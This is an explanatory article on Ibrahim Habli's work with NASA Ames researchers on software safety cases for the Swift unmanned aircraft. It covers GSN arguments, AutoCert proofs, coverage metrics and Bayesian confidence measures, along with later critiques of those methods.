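# Ibrahim Habli's work with NASA researchers on software safety cases for unmanned aircraft

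## Safety cases and the approval of unmanned aircraft around 2010

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators have long asked for one in industries such as nuclear power and rail. American civil aviation regulators instead mostly approved software after checking that the developers had carried out a prescribed set of activities. That approach was hard to apply to unmanned aircraft, because around 2010 the United States had few rules that fitted them.

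Between 2011 and 2015 Ibrahim Habli, a software safety researcher at the University of York in England, wrote three papers with Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They examined how engineers can argue that an aircraft and its software are safe, and how far to trust that argument. Their main example was the Swift, an experimental electric aircraft then under development at Ames.

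### The authors and their joint papers

Denney and Pai were NASA contractors. In 2011 they worked for SGT in the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames. By 2020 their employer was KBR Wyle Services, and NASA credited them in *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) with AdvoCATE, a toolset for building assurance cases. "Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" and also covers arguments about properties other than safety.

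Habli completed his doctorate at the University of York in 2009 and was a research and teaching fellow there when the collaboration began. He is now Professor of Safety-Critical Systems there. His staff page, *Prof Ibrahim Habli*, also lists him as director of SAINTS, a doctoral training center in safe AI, and research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which York runs in partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation.

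The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page for *Ewen Denney*, has three research papers by the trio, with Habli as last author on each:

- *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011), four pages on putting numbers to the confidence that a safety argument deserves.
- *Perspectives on software safety case development for unmanned aircraft* (2012), eight pages on the experience of building a safety case for an unmanned aircraft, and for its autopilot software in particular.
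- *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), four pages on managing safety throughout a system's life.

The three also helped to found ASSURE, a workshop on assurance cases that first met in San Francisco in 2013.

Denney, Pai and Josef Pohl described the Swift work in detail in a longer report to NASA, *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011). Habli is not an author, but they thank him in the acknowledgments for discussions on safety cases.

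### What a safety case contains

Denney and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and an argument that links the two. A claim is a statement that the safety case must support. Many claims concern hazards, which are conditions of the system or its surroundings that could lead to an accident. The argument shows a reviewer which result supports which claim and why that result should be enough, an explanation that test reports alone lack.

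Some definitions of a safety case do not explicitly require an argument. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, defines a safety case as a document that provides "substantial evidence" that a system meets its safety objectives. In a later paper, *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, Denney and Pai note that some guidance leaves the argument implicit while other guidance requires it to be explicit.

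The researchers drew their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at York. Each kind of statement has its own shape, and arrows show what supports what. A draft of the 2011 joint paper includes a small example about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too steep, so an autopilot needs the correct value. One branch of the diagram runs as follows.

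| GSN element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The autopilot module calculates the correct angle of attack |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue that the computation is correct |
| Sub-claim | Rectangle | The specification for computing the angle is correct |
| Sub-claim | Rectangle | The program code implements that specification correctly |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The formula for angle of attack in flight control theory |
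| Evidence for the specification | Circle | The outcome of a review by the aircraft design team |
| Evidence for the code | Circle | A proof of correctness |

The proof is a formal verification, a mathematical demonstration that program code meets a written specification. It came from AutoCert, a NASA Ames tool that checks code in this way and records the steps. Both sub-claims are necessary because even a flawless proof is of little use if the specification contains the wrong formula, and reviewing the formula cannot detect an error in the code.

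Together they still do not establish the top claim, because the autopilot also depends on a Pitot probe, the sensor that measures the airflow. The full diagram therefore has another branch, which rests on wind tunnel data and the manufacturer's datasheets. People who draw GSN diagrams attach a small diamond to any branch they know is unfinished, so that readers can see something is missing.

### Two routes to approval

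In 2010, the established route to approval for software on civil aircraft was DO-178B, a standard from 1992. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe how it works in *Software safety*. Developers first assign the software a level based on how badly a failure of its function would affect safety. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives they must meet and how independent the checking must be. Approval then depends on showing that the developers met those objectives, an approach called process-based certification.

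Certifiers judge the process because nobody can measure the product well enough. At the top software level, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, the corresponding target is one failure in a billion flying hours. Testing before release can generally demonstrate rates of about one in a thousand to one in ten thousand hours. Habli and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that confirming the billion-hour figure by testing would take 114,155 years, which is a billion hours converted into years. DO-178B avoids this problem because it explicitly does not link software levels to failure rates.

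Habli and his York colleagues thought this left too much implicit. Good methods do not guarantee a good product, and they quote John McDermid, also of York, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes yield software with lower failure rates. McDermid acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. Habli and his colleagues wanted to keep process, because a rigorous one gives grounds for trusting the test results and proofs it produces. They also wanted an explicit argument about the product, showing for each safety function of the software why the particular evidence justifies confidence that the function works.

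The argument for the older route is its safety record. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) observed that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty software requirements. He thought DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, probably rests on a sound safety argument that the drafting committee never wrote down.

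That is a serious argument for leaving airliner software alone. It carries less weight for a new kind of aircraft, because the record applies to the designs that produced it. Rushby acknowledged this limit for new kinds of system in general. DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, permits alternative methods if the applicant explains why they meet the objectives. But the standard gives no explicit rationale for the original methods, so an applicant has trouble showing that a substitute is as good.

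### Where regulators already required safety cases

Britain was well ahead in using explicit safety arguments. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) names defense, nuclear power and rail as sectors where a new system needs a safety case before approval. Part of the reason is the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which gives employers a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company under such a duty has to explain why what it did was enough.

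Safety cases also gained support after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended them for offshore installations in 1990. Denney, in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, links that recommendation to the Ministry of Defence's adoption of the approach in its standard 00-56 in 2004. York, where GSN originated, was close to these developments.

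By 2011 the use of safety cases had spread to some products sold in the United States. ISO 26262, the new international standard for road vehicle electronics, required a safety case, and the Food and Drug Administration recommended one in draft guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients.

### Why unmanned aircraft raised the question

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its ground stations, control links and crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first authorized unmanned flights in shared American airspace in 1990, and twenty years later it was still approving them case by case. A public body such as NASA applied for a certificate of waiver or authorization, which covered a specific operation for a limited period. A private company could get an experimental certificate, which allowed research, demonstrations and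 crew training but not paid work.

Demand for the public certificates was rising quickly. The FAA issued 146 in 2009, and State Aviation Journal's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2010) reported 268 for 2010, before the year was over, on 133 types of aircraft. That is about two per type, so an FAA reviewer who understood one design had little chance to reuse that knowledge.

Unmanned aircraft differed widely in design. Federal material in the Alaska Legislature's *Excerpts from FAA, Gao, and Other Federal Documents Governing UAS Use* gives wingspans from four inches to 246 feet and weights from about four ounces to over 25,600 pounds. Their uses ranged from police work to monitoring forest fires. Some safety functions that pilots had always performed in the cockpit, such as avoiding collisions, could now be handled partly by people and equipment on the ground.

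Existing rules assumed that pilots were on board their aircraft. The hardest rule to apply to unmanned aircraft was the requirement that pilots see and avoid other aircraft, which nobody can literally do from the ground. Manufacturers hoped to use sensors instead. At a public forum in Washington in April 2008, several of them predicted reliable technology as early as 2012, but doubted that policy, airworthiness standards and operating rules would be ready in time, according to AeroSafety World's *Detect, Sense and Avoid* (2008). In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found no suitable sensing technology and no provisions in FAA regulations for the issues that unmanned aircraft raise.

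In March 2008, the FAA issued *Interim Operational Approval Guidance 08-01* for unmanned aircraft. The FAA acknowledged that these aircraft did not comply with several sections of the federal aviation rules and therefore needed some other means of compliance. Much of the guidance restricted how they could be flown. Routine flights could not pass over populated areas, and flights outside Class A airspace (the high-altitude band where airliners cruise) had to take place in daylight. The FAA accepted some degree of autonomy, which most unmanned aircraft already had, but outside specially reserved areas a pilot had to be able to intervene. It did not authorize fully autonomous aircraft in the national airspace.

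Denney and colleagues report that the guidance also treated a safety case as "an alternate method of compliance" with the requirements for operational approval. They gave this as one reason for choosing an unmanned aircraft as their test subject. Their main reason was that NASA was building the Swift at Ames, which gave them easy access to the aircraft and its developers.

It is unclear how wide an opening this was. In their later paper, Denney and Pai describe the safety case that the FAA wanted for certain operations as a risk management document in a set format, covering at least the operating environment, the hazards, the risks and the measures against them. An applicant could complete such a document without drawing a York-style argument. The Ames researchers were offering the FAA more than it had asked for, and they still had to show that the extra work was worthwhile.

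### The practical problems

Building a safety case took considerable work. Denney and colleagues complained in 2011 that most safety case tools offered little beyond drawing boxes and arrows, so engineers built the argument by hand. They usually did so after the software was finished, when it was too late to change the design if the argument exposed a risk. Developers who revised their software every few weeks would also have to keep revising the diagram.

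The size of safety cases made this worse. *Safety Case Development* had already warned that they were growing larger, more complex and more costly to produce. An argument that covers individual pieces of code may grow faster than the code, because new software must satisfy additional requirements. The Ames team wanted views and queries that would let readers see one part of the argument at a time.

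The evidence was also mixed. A unit test, a simulation run and a formal proof give different degrees of assurance, and an aircraft safety case also relies on textbooks, engineering tables and expert judgment. The researchers used the term "heterogeneous" for an argument that combines formal proofs with such informal material, and they wanted to trace every item in it to the code it concerned.

Proofs depend on assumptions that a reader may never see. In the angle-of-attack example, the specification includes a calibration constant for the Pitot probe. If that constant is wrong, the aircraft gets a wrong angle even though the proof is still valid. A safety case should state such assumptions, but in 2011 people compiled them by hand and could include only the ones they noticed.

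The last problem was whether a finished safety case could be trusted. Denney and colleagues wrote of "serious concerns" about current practice, and Britain had a recent example. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, which reported in October 2009, found that the people who prepared it had missed the fire hazard and left other hazards unresolved. It also found that those involved had worked on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of service. Haddon-Cave warned that safety cases had encouraged a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

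This kind of confirmation bias became a standard objection to safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists it among the published criticisms, citing a 2011 paper by Nancy Leveson, alongside the complaint that safety cases handle confidence and uncertainty badly. To address the other problems, Denney, Pai and Pohl proposed software that would generate much of the argument automatically. This reduces the work of writing a safety case but does not obviously reduce confirmation bias. The Nimrod safety case failed because nobody seriously tried to find fault with it, and finding fault could become harder if software can quickly produce long, orderly arguments.

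## Building the safety case for the Swift autopilot, 2010 to 2012

Denney, Pai and Pohl built part of a safety case for the Swift, running continuously from the claim that the whole system is safe down to individual lines of autopilot code. They wrote the upper part by hand from a hazard analysis and used software to generate the lower part from AutoCert's proofs. In their contractor report to NASA, Denney and colleagues call the result a fragment of a preliminary safety case.

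### The aircraft and its autopilot

The Swift was originally a piloted ultralight flying wing. In *The Autonomous Swift*, Sigler describes the conversion to autonomous flight as a mostly volunteer effort by a small team at Ames. The unmanned version was electric, with large battery packs that could explode. It also glided so well that it could travel very far after losing power, which made it harder to keep a failing aircraft inside a test range.

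The full system consisted of one aircraft, a primary and a secondary ground station, and two radio links. One link carried the pilot's direct commands, while the other carried flight data to the ground and commands from the ground station. Either a pilot or the onboard computer could fly the aircraft, and the primary pilot could switch between them at any time. During landing, the autopilot usually lined the aircraft up with the runway. A pilot took over before the flare, when the nose comes up just before touchdown, because the team was unsure how the autopilot would handle a sudden gust.

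The autopilot has two main parts. A flight management system keeps track of the current command, such as flying to a waypoint or landing. A controller then calculates the signals that move the control surfaces. Much of this software came from the Exploration Aerial Vehicle (EAV), an unmanned Cessna that the same team had already flown.

Denney and colleagues note that the inherited control code they examined was specific to the EAV, although they considered its general principles common to all autopilots. The EAV had separate ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and elevators, which pitch it up or down. The Swift had eight control surfaces, some of which controlled both roll and pitch. The safety case therefore needs a further argument to connect a proof about the EAV's aileron code to a claim about how the Swift moves.

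The flight team's own approach to safety gave software a minor role. The team had not carried out a comprehensive hazard analysis of the Swift, partly because most components were off the shelf and partly because this was a research project. It relied instead on keeping the aircraft within the test range, even if it crashed there. If the main pilot link failed, the usual fallbacks were a second pilot link, then the autopilot, then a forced spiral to the ground.

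Denney and colleagues acknowledge that, on this view, a safety case need only show that the aircraft stays within the range. They also included the vehicle and its software. One reason to do so is that any flight beyond the pilot's line of sight would rely on the autopilot.

### From hazards to requirements

The researchers started with a list of hazards from the EAV. They added others by brainstorming and by reading the Swift's design documents, then asked Corey Ippolito, a NASA engineer who worked on the aircraft, to confirm the additions. They estimated how likely each hazard was and how severe its consequences would be. They combined the two estimates into a risk category, which determined whether the hazard needed specific measures to reduce it.

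Failure of the autopilot module during the approach to landing, for example, received a likelihood of "remote" and a severity of "hazardous", which put it in a category the researchers treated as potentially unacceptable. They listed possible causes of autopilot failures, including timing errors, memory corruption, a wrong specification and a wrong implementation.

These ratings were placeholders because the researchers lacked the data and expert knowledge to establish the Swift's actual risks. They left parts of the table blank for the same reason. Any conclusion about the aircraft's safety would depend on the ratings, although the method does not.

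They derived three high-level requirements from the hazards: the autopilot had to interpret commands correctly, execute safe maneuvers for all commands, and maintain accurate information about the aircraft's state. They targeted the second requirement in the first year and narrowed it to calculating the control signals for the aileron and the elevator.

This narrows the scope considerably and leaves open whether the specification itself is safe, for example whether it permits too steep a bank. The engineers addressed this by limiting the Swift's speed, pitch and roll. They set the pitch and roll limits conservatively because wind makes the true angle of attack uncertain.

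### The hand-built argument

The top claim is that the Swift is safe at a given site, in certain weather, for a specified mission and in a specific configuration. These conditions are necessary because scripts change the software between missions by selecting which modules to load and setting many of their parameters.

Below this claim, the researchers had to choose whether to divide the hazards first by phase of flight or by aircraft subsystem. Dividing by phase makes it easier to deal with hazards whose risk changes during a flight. For instance, a failed nose wheel actuator poses no risk of an accident in cruise, but it does during the flare. Dividing by subsystem makes the argument easier to maintain and to split into modules. The part of the argument they developed narrows from the descent phase to the avionics, then to the software, the autopilot and finally the autopilot's controller.

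At the software level, the argument shifts from showing that the autopilot is safe to showing that it is correct. This shift needs a justification because some software errors are harmless. The researchers stated as context that incorrect behavior by this software is unsafe. They also marked the claim that the autopilot is correct as unfinished, because a correct design and a correct implementation might not be enough to establish it.

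### Proving the aileron calculation

The researchers analyzed the aileron signal during a landing, while the aircraft follows a line between two waypoints. First, the controller compares the aircraft's position with the line and calculates a desired heading. It then converts the difference between the current and desired headings into a desired roll angle. Finally, it converts the difference between the current and desired roll into a signal for the aileron. The conversions use a standard feedback formula, known as a PID controller:

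output = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × (previous error − current error)

P, I and D are gains, fixed numbers that determine how strongly the aircraft reacts. For the aileron, the scripts set P to 0.5 and both I and D to zero. A roll error of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, therefore gave a signal of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Denney and Pai explain in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* that AutoCert checks such code in two phases. In the first phase, it matches the code against schemas, patterns that describe what a piece of code computes. In one schema, applying the aileron controller to a roll error gives a desired aileron setting. AutoCert uses these matches to generate verification conditions, logical formulas that must hold if the code meets its specification. In the second phase, automated theorem provers try to derive the formulas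 from a set of axioms.

AutoCert generated 51 conditions for the aileron and 13 for the elevator, and a suite of five theorem provers proved all 64. Most of the aileron conditions concerned adjustments to angles and signs. For example, if the heading error is more than π radians (180 degrees), the shorter turn is in the other direction, so the code subtracts 2π. An axiom states that the result is still a heading error.

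The proof of correctness establishes only that the final variable is a desired aileron setting, derived through the right sequence of quantities. The schema does not include the gains, so the same proof would hold if P were 500 instead of 0.5. Another axiom states that the negative of a desired heading change is also a desired heading change. These values represent turns in opposite directions, so a proof that can use this axiom does not rule out a wrong sign at that step. The proof can still expose code that confuses a roll angle with a heading or uses a current value in place of a desired one.

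### Turning the proof into claims

AutoCert records each variable it analyzes, the line of code that computes it, the verification conditions to prove and the other variables it depends on. A conversion program turns this record into a tree. The property of each variable becomes a claim, and the variables it depends on become sub-claims. Verification conditions also become claims, with their proofs as evidence.

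To mark where this tree should join the hand-built argument, the researchers tagged the aileron and elevator claims with the label "autocert" and a number identifying the matching formal requirement. The program then replaced each tagged claim with the top of the corresponding generated tree. It could also extract requirements from tagged claims for AutoCert to check.

The complete chain for the aileron runs from a hazard to a line of code.

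| Source | Step |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Hazard: the autopilot module fails during the approach to landing |
| Hazard analysis | Requirement: the autopilot executes safe maneuvers for all commands |
| Hazard analysis | Narrower requirement: the autopilot correctly computes the aileron signal |
| Hand-built argument | Claim: measures are in place against software failures during descent |
| Hand-built argument | Claim: the autopilot module is correct |
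| Hand-built argument | Claim: the controller code is correct for each control surface |
| Hand-built argument, tagged | Claim: the controller code is correct for the aileron signal |
| Generated argument | Claim: line 542 of the file ap.cpp computes a desired aileron setting |
| Generated argument | Sub-claim: the value that line 542 uses as the roll error is a roll error |
| Generated argument | Evidence: proofs of the verification conditions for line 542 |

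The generated argument continues from the roll error back through the desired roll and heading to the aircraft's position and waypoints. Denney and colleagues inspected its line numbers and dependencies and found them correct. This inspection checked the conversion, but not whether the axioms and assumptions were true.

### What the proof takes for granted

The aileron proof depends on 20 external assumptions. One is that the variable for the current heading contains the current heading, which comes from sensors. Before each flight, the team had to rotate the aircraft to calibrate its magnetometer, since magnetic material on board distorts the reading. The written calibration procedure is therefore part of the evidence for a claim about software.

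The axioms need support too. Engineers can assume an axiom is true, inspect it, or test it against a computational model they have inspected. Denney and colleagues stress that their axioms and schemas for the autopilot were preliminary and not yet validated. AutoCert also assumes that low-level library functions, such as the one that calculates the distance from a point to a line, meet their specifications, so someone has to test or inspect those functions separately.

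Parameter values need a different kind of justification. Engineers choose control gains partly by modeling how the aircraft responds to small disturbances:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the aircraft's state, u is the control inputs, and A and B describe how x and u, respectively, affect the motion. The solutions contain terms of the form e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of A, a number that characterizes one of the aircraft's natural motions. If λ has a positive real part, that motion grows over time and the aircraft is unstable.

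This model treats pitching and sideways motion as independent, which is reasonable only for small angles. The team justified this partly by standard theory for fixed-wing aircraft and partly by experience, since pilots had never noticed behavior in test flights that contradicted the assumption. The team also tested the system in stages, starting with a desktop simulation, then adding the ground stations and the real actuators, and finally using real sensors.

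Basir, Denney and Fischer had already combined such material with proofs in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, which applied AutoCert to spacecraft navigation software. They let engineers attach justifications, test results and inspection records to the formal assumptions and requirements. One justification was that five decimal places were accurate enough for an angular velocity value. Engineers could also record that an expert had inspected the test data behind another piece of evidence.

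Including the proof in the argument makes these dependencies visible. Denney and Pai point out that if a safety case cites only a tool's success in finding a proof, a reviewer has little basis for judging whether to trust the result or whether it supports the claim. But including the proof also makes the argument much longer. The two calculations took up 51 lines of code and produced 154 claims, or about three per line. Denney and colleagues accepted that this was too much detail for some purposes and proposed grouping the claims into a hierarchy.

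### Measuring the slice

The researchers evaluated the result by counting claims and lines of code. They called a claim "developed" if the argument beneath it led all the way to evidence.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Developed claims in the whole slice | 157 of 220 | 0.71 |
| Developed claims about hazards | 151 of 204 | 0.74 |
| Developed claims about safe maneuvers | 148 of 184 | 0.80 |
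| Developed claims about the aileron and elevator calculations | 136 of 154 | 0.88 |
| Automatically generated claims in the whole slice | 152 of 220 | 0.69 |
| Verified lines of code for the two calculations | 47 of 51 | 0.92 |

The number of generated claims should equal the number of claims about the two calculations, but the contractor report gives 152 for one and 154 for the other. The discrepancy changes the automated share by only about one percentage point.

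The verified code consisted of 42 of 44 lines for the aileron and 5 of 7 for the elevator. AutoCert did not process the other four lines because the researchers had not written schemas for them. The 92% therefore applies to two calculations, a very small part of the autopilot. (The 51 lines are also unrelated to the 51 verification conditions for the aileron.)

Hazard coverage is the easiest figure to misread. The researchers considered 14 component-failure hazards. They had 149 developed claims for avionics failure and 2 for actuator failure, and dividing this total of 151 by the 204 claims about hazards in the slice gives 0.74. The other 12 hazards had no developed claims, yet they barely affected the result because the denominator includes only claims that have been written.

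Denney and colleagues therefore added a second figure, the share of hazards with any developed claims, which is 2 of 14, or 0.14. This shows the missing hazards, but it counts a hazard as covered even if its argument has barely begun. The first figure, 0.74, helps because it measures how much of the existing argument reaches evidence. Reporting only 0.74 would make the safety case look mostly finished, while reporting only 0.14 would hide how much work had gone into one of the hazards.

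The researchers also tried correcting the first figure by adding one undeveloped claim for each missing hazard, which lowered it only to 151 of 216, or 0.70. One claim is a very low estimate of what a hazard requires, since avionics failure already had 149 developed claims. The researchers acknowledged that there was no well-defined way to know the right number in advance.

Automation also affects these ratios. Without the 154 claims about the two calculations, the slice has 66 claims, of which 21 (32%) were developed. The overall figure of 71% thus mostly reflects AutoCert's ability to produce many small claims with evidence attached. The argument connecting those calculations to the safety of the aircraft was less complete and still depended on human work. In *AdvoCATE*, their paper on the toolset that supported this work, Denney, Pai and Pohl caution that metrics alone do not necessarily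 amount to an assessment.

NASA had also asked for a measure of understandability. The researchers proposed rating each element of the argument from "very low" to "very high" and calculating the proportion that readers understood. They reported no results, so the project had no evidence on one of its main objectives, helping the many people involved in safety assurance understand it better. A single score would also depend heavily on who did the rating, since an aircraft designer and a software specialist would probably find different parts difficult.

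### Why the slice could not show that the Swift was safe

The researchers aimed to demonstrate a method from end to end, and they deliberately left most of the safety case unwritten. They developed only one of the six high-level safety requirements from the hazard analysis, and their argument about software covered only the descent. They excluded the ground control software, the communication link and the wider airspace, and did not formally analyze operating procedures. They had also not yet checked the autopilot for problems such as division by zero or deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely.

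The conventional route would have involved much more work, according to an appendix by Joe Wlad, who advised the project on FAA certification. If a software defect could contribute to a catastrophic failure, all the software on the aircraft would have to meet the highest level of DO-178B unless the design isolated faults. That included the Windows operating system, device drivers and navigation software as well as the autopilot. For existing software, engineers would have to reconstruct the requirements and design documents from the code, then write and run tests against the requirements.

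The Swift did not need a safety case for its planned flights. NASA could assess the airworthiness of its own aircraft, and the FAA certificate that the team wanted did not require a safety or risk analysis. But the application was on hold when the researchers wrote their report, because the team could not yet provide an airworthiness statement. The team built the safety case as research alongside the approval process, and no regulator had to decide whether to accept it.

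After the first report, Denney, Pai and Pohl presented the method for automatically combining hand-built and generated arguments in *Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2012), at a conference in Paris. Denney and Pai used the Swift again in a longer journal article, *Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases* (2014). They still described the aircraft's safety case as "interim" and presented an end-to-end fragment of it.

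## Confidence and certification: the joint papers of 2011 and 2012

The coverage figures for the Swift measure how much of its safety argument is backed by evidence, but a claim can have evidence and still deserve little trust. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, a paper from a 2011 software engineering symposium in Banff, Canada, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a way to calculate how much confidence a claim deserves. They tried it on the claim that the Swift's autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack.

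Earlier that year, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon had proposed a qualitative method. Engineers would write a separate confidence argument, in which they identify the assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that limit confidence in the safety argument) and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. In the contractor report, Denney and colleagues objected that there was little guidance on when a remaining gap is acceptable. A regulator would end up using one qualitative argument to judge another. Denney and colleagues hoped that numbers would make the decision more rigorous, while GSN diagrams would still communicate the argument.

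### The angle-of-attack network

The evidence for the claim consists of the wind tunnel data, the designers' review of the formula, AutoCert's proof and the Pitot probe's datasheets. In a draft of the joint paper, Denney and colleagues list five main sources of uncertainty:

- The probe may fail and give wrong values. (For simplicity, they assumed that the conversion of its signal to digital form is perfect.)
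- The specification may be wrong, because of either the calibration or the formula.
- The code may be wrong despite the proof, because each verification tool could contain an error.
- The sub-claims may not be enough to establish the claim above them.
- The context given for a claim or strategy may be inappropriate.

Tests can supply figures for probe failures and calibration errors, but the other estimates depend on judgment. For the estimate about the proof, the researchers relied on the developers of the verification tools, who know the tools best but also have a stake in the result.

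The researchers combined these estimates in a Bayesian network, a graph whose links show how belief in one uncertain quantity depends on belief in others. Each quantity has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, so "high" runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

For each basic source of uncertainty, they described confidence with a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled so that the remaining probability adds up to 1. Its center is the initial estimate of confidence, and its variance reflects how sure people are of that estimate. In the contractor report, the distribution for the proof has a center of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01. The distribution for the calibration has the same center but a variance of 0.05, so that estimate is less certain.

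A claim with several supports gets another truncated normal distribution, centered on the weighted average of its supports. Its variance is 1 divided by the sum of the weights. Confidence in the computation, for example, depends equally on the proof and the specification:

center = (100 × proof + 100 × specification) / 200

variance = 1 / (100 + 100) = 0.005

The size of the weights matters here as well as their ratio. Doubling both weights leaves the average unchanged but halves this variance, so the result looks more certain without any new evidence.

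For the top claim, the contractor report gives a mean of 0.7257 and a variance of 0.0145, which the researchers read as "high". The result is fairly spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. On a bell curve with these values, roughly 59% of the probability falls in the "high" band, 26% in "very high" and 15% below 0.6.

The paper does not give all of its network's settings. Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center reconstructed them by trial and error in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Their version reproduces the published percentages to within 0.9 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from their weights.

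| What the confidence concerns | Basis for the estimate | Reconstructed center | Share of the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of probe failure | Datasheets | 0.85 | 1/4 |
| Accurate calibration | Wind tunnel experiment | 0.95 | 1/8 |
| Correct formula | Review by the designers | 0.85 | 1/8 |
| Correct proof | Judgment of the tool developers | 0.90 | 1/4 |
| Sufficient argument | Judgment | 0.50 | 1/8 |
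| Appropriate context | Judgment | 0.50 | 1/8 |

The weighted average of these centers is 0.79. Cutting the curves off at 1 removes more of the upper side than the lower, which lowers the result to about 0.73. The two values of 0.50 have a wide spread, so they represent little opinion on whether the argument is sufficient or its context is appropriate.

### When strong evidence offsets weak evidence

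Averaging can overstate confidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose confidence in the proof is 0.9 and confidence in the specification is 0.1. With equal weights, confidence in the computation centers on 0.5, or "medium". But a proof that code matches a specification gives little assurance if the specification is almost certainly wrong. If the two numbers are probabilities and the computation is right only if both the proof and the specification are, confidence in the computation cannot exceed 0.1. It is 0.09 if the two are independent.

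Different weights would not solve this, because the claim depends on both supports and an average lets one substitute for the other. The specification would need 87.5% of the weight to bring the result down to 0.2, the upper edge of "very low". But with those weights, a specification at 0.9 and a discredited proof at 0.1 would give 0.8, which counts as "very high".

The reconstructed network behaves the same way. If the designers found that the formula was wrong, and confidence in it fell to zero, the mean for the top claim would fall from 0.73 to about 0.63, which is still "high" even though the autopilot would be using the wrong formula.

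Graydon and Holloway found that strong evidence could mask missing or contrary evidence in six of the twelve methods they examined, including this one. They also considered evidence taken from an entirely different system. The context would then be completely inappropriate, but the network might still support accepting the claim. With the reconstructed weights, reducing confidence in the context from 0.5 to zero would lower the final average by only about 0.06.

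Graydon and Holloway quote the published paper, in which Denney, Pai and Habli call their work a "preliminary investigation" and acknowledge that choosing the initial distributions is "problematic" when only subjective judgment is available. According to the contractor report, the weights need further investigation, although equal weights seemed reasonable if the strategies in the argument were equally important. Someone would also have to justify the structure of the network and its independence assumptions, which are the places where it leaves out a link between two quantities.

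The contractor report suggests basing some of the judgments on measurements such as hazard coverage. Judgment would still be needed, because hazard coverage for the Swift was 0.74 or 0.14 depending on how it was defined.

### Criticism and attempts at repair

Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, doubted that such networks give usefully accurate results, because much of the input is expert opinion and people could plausibly model the same system with different networks. He warned that the calculations might produce "superficially plausible nonsense", a phrase he took from the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. He was skeptical of the non-numerical methods too, although he was an author of the rival proposal for confidence arguments in words.

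Graydon proposed an experiment to address part of the question. Researchers would randomly divide safety experts into two groups and give both the same certification evidence. One group would estimate confidence with a Bayesian network, and the other with a simpler method, such as marking parts of the argument in traffic-light colors. If the network helped, its users should agree more often than the other group. Disagreement would show that some of the experts were wrong, though agreement would not prove them right. Graydon also wanted to ask the experts how much they trusted their own estimates, to check whether using the network led them to trust those estimates more than was justified.

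In their review, Graydon and Holloway found no empirical assessment of the 2011 method. They also noted that the paper gives no test for deciding whether a calculated result justifies putting a system into service. Without such a test, a regulator who receives a result of "high" does not know whether it is enough.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, traced the problem to what such networks do when a premise is false. In ordinary probability, belief in a conclusion has two parts:

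P(conclusion) = P(conclusion and all premises true) + P(conclusion and at least one premise false)

The second part requires estimating how likely the conclusion is when its support has failed, which people can rarely do reliably. Nešić and colleagues therefore calculate only the first part, which gives a lower limit. For the invented example above, assuming independence and a perfect inference, the limit is 0.09.

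Nešić and colleagues tested their method on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. For a system with 20 hazards, belief in its safety fell from 0.56 to 0.057 when the evidence for one hazard was missing. But the same kind of argument with two hazards scored 0.81, so belief also falls as the number of hazards grows, even if nothing is wrong with the evidence. Nešić's team accepts that the approval threshold must therefore depend on the system's complexity, and leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

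In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize the 2011 network for not modeling dependencies among the sub-claims, because its links largely copy those of the safety argument. For example, one misunderstanding about the probe could affect both the calibration and the review of the formula. They consider modeling such dependencies the main benefit of a Bayesian network, and say this kind of network needs human insight because the argument does not record them. This weakens the contractor report's suggestion that generating the network automatically from the argument could help justify the network's structure.

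In their own approach, reviewers first look for reasons why each claim might be false and decide whether the argument is logically sound. A specification with a confidence of 0.1 would fail at this stage, so reviewers would not calculate an average. They estimate confidence only after this stage, using different formulas for different kinds of reasoning.

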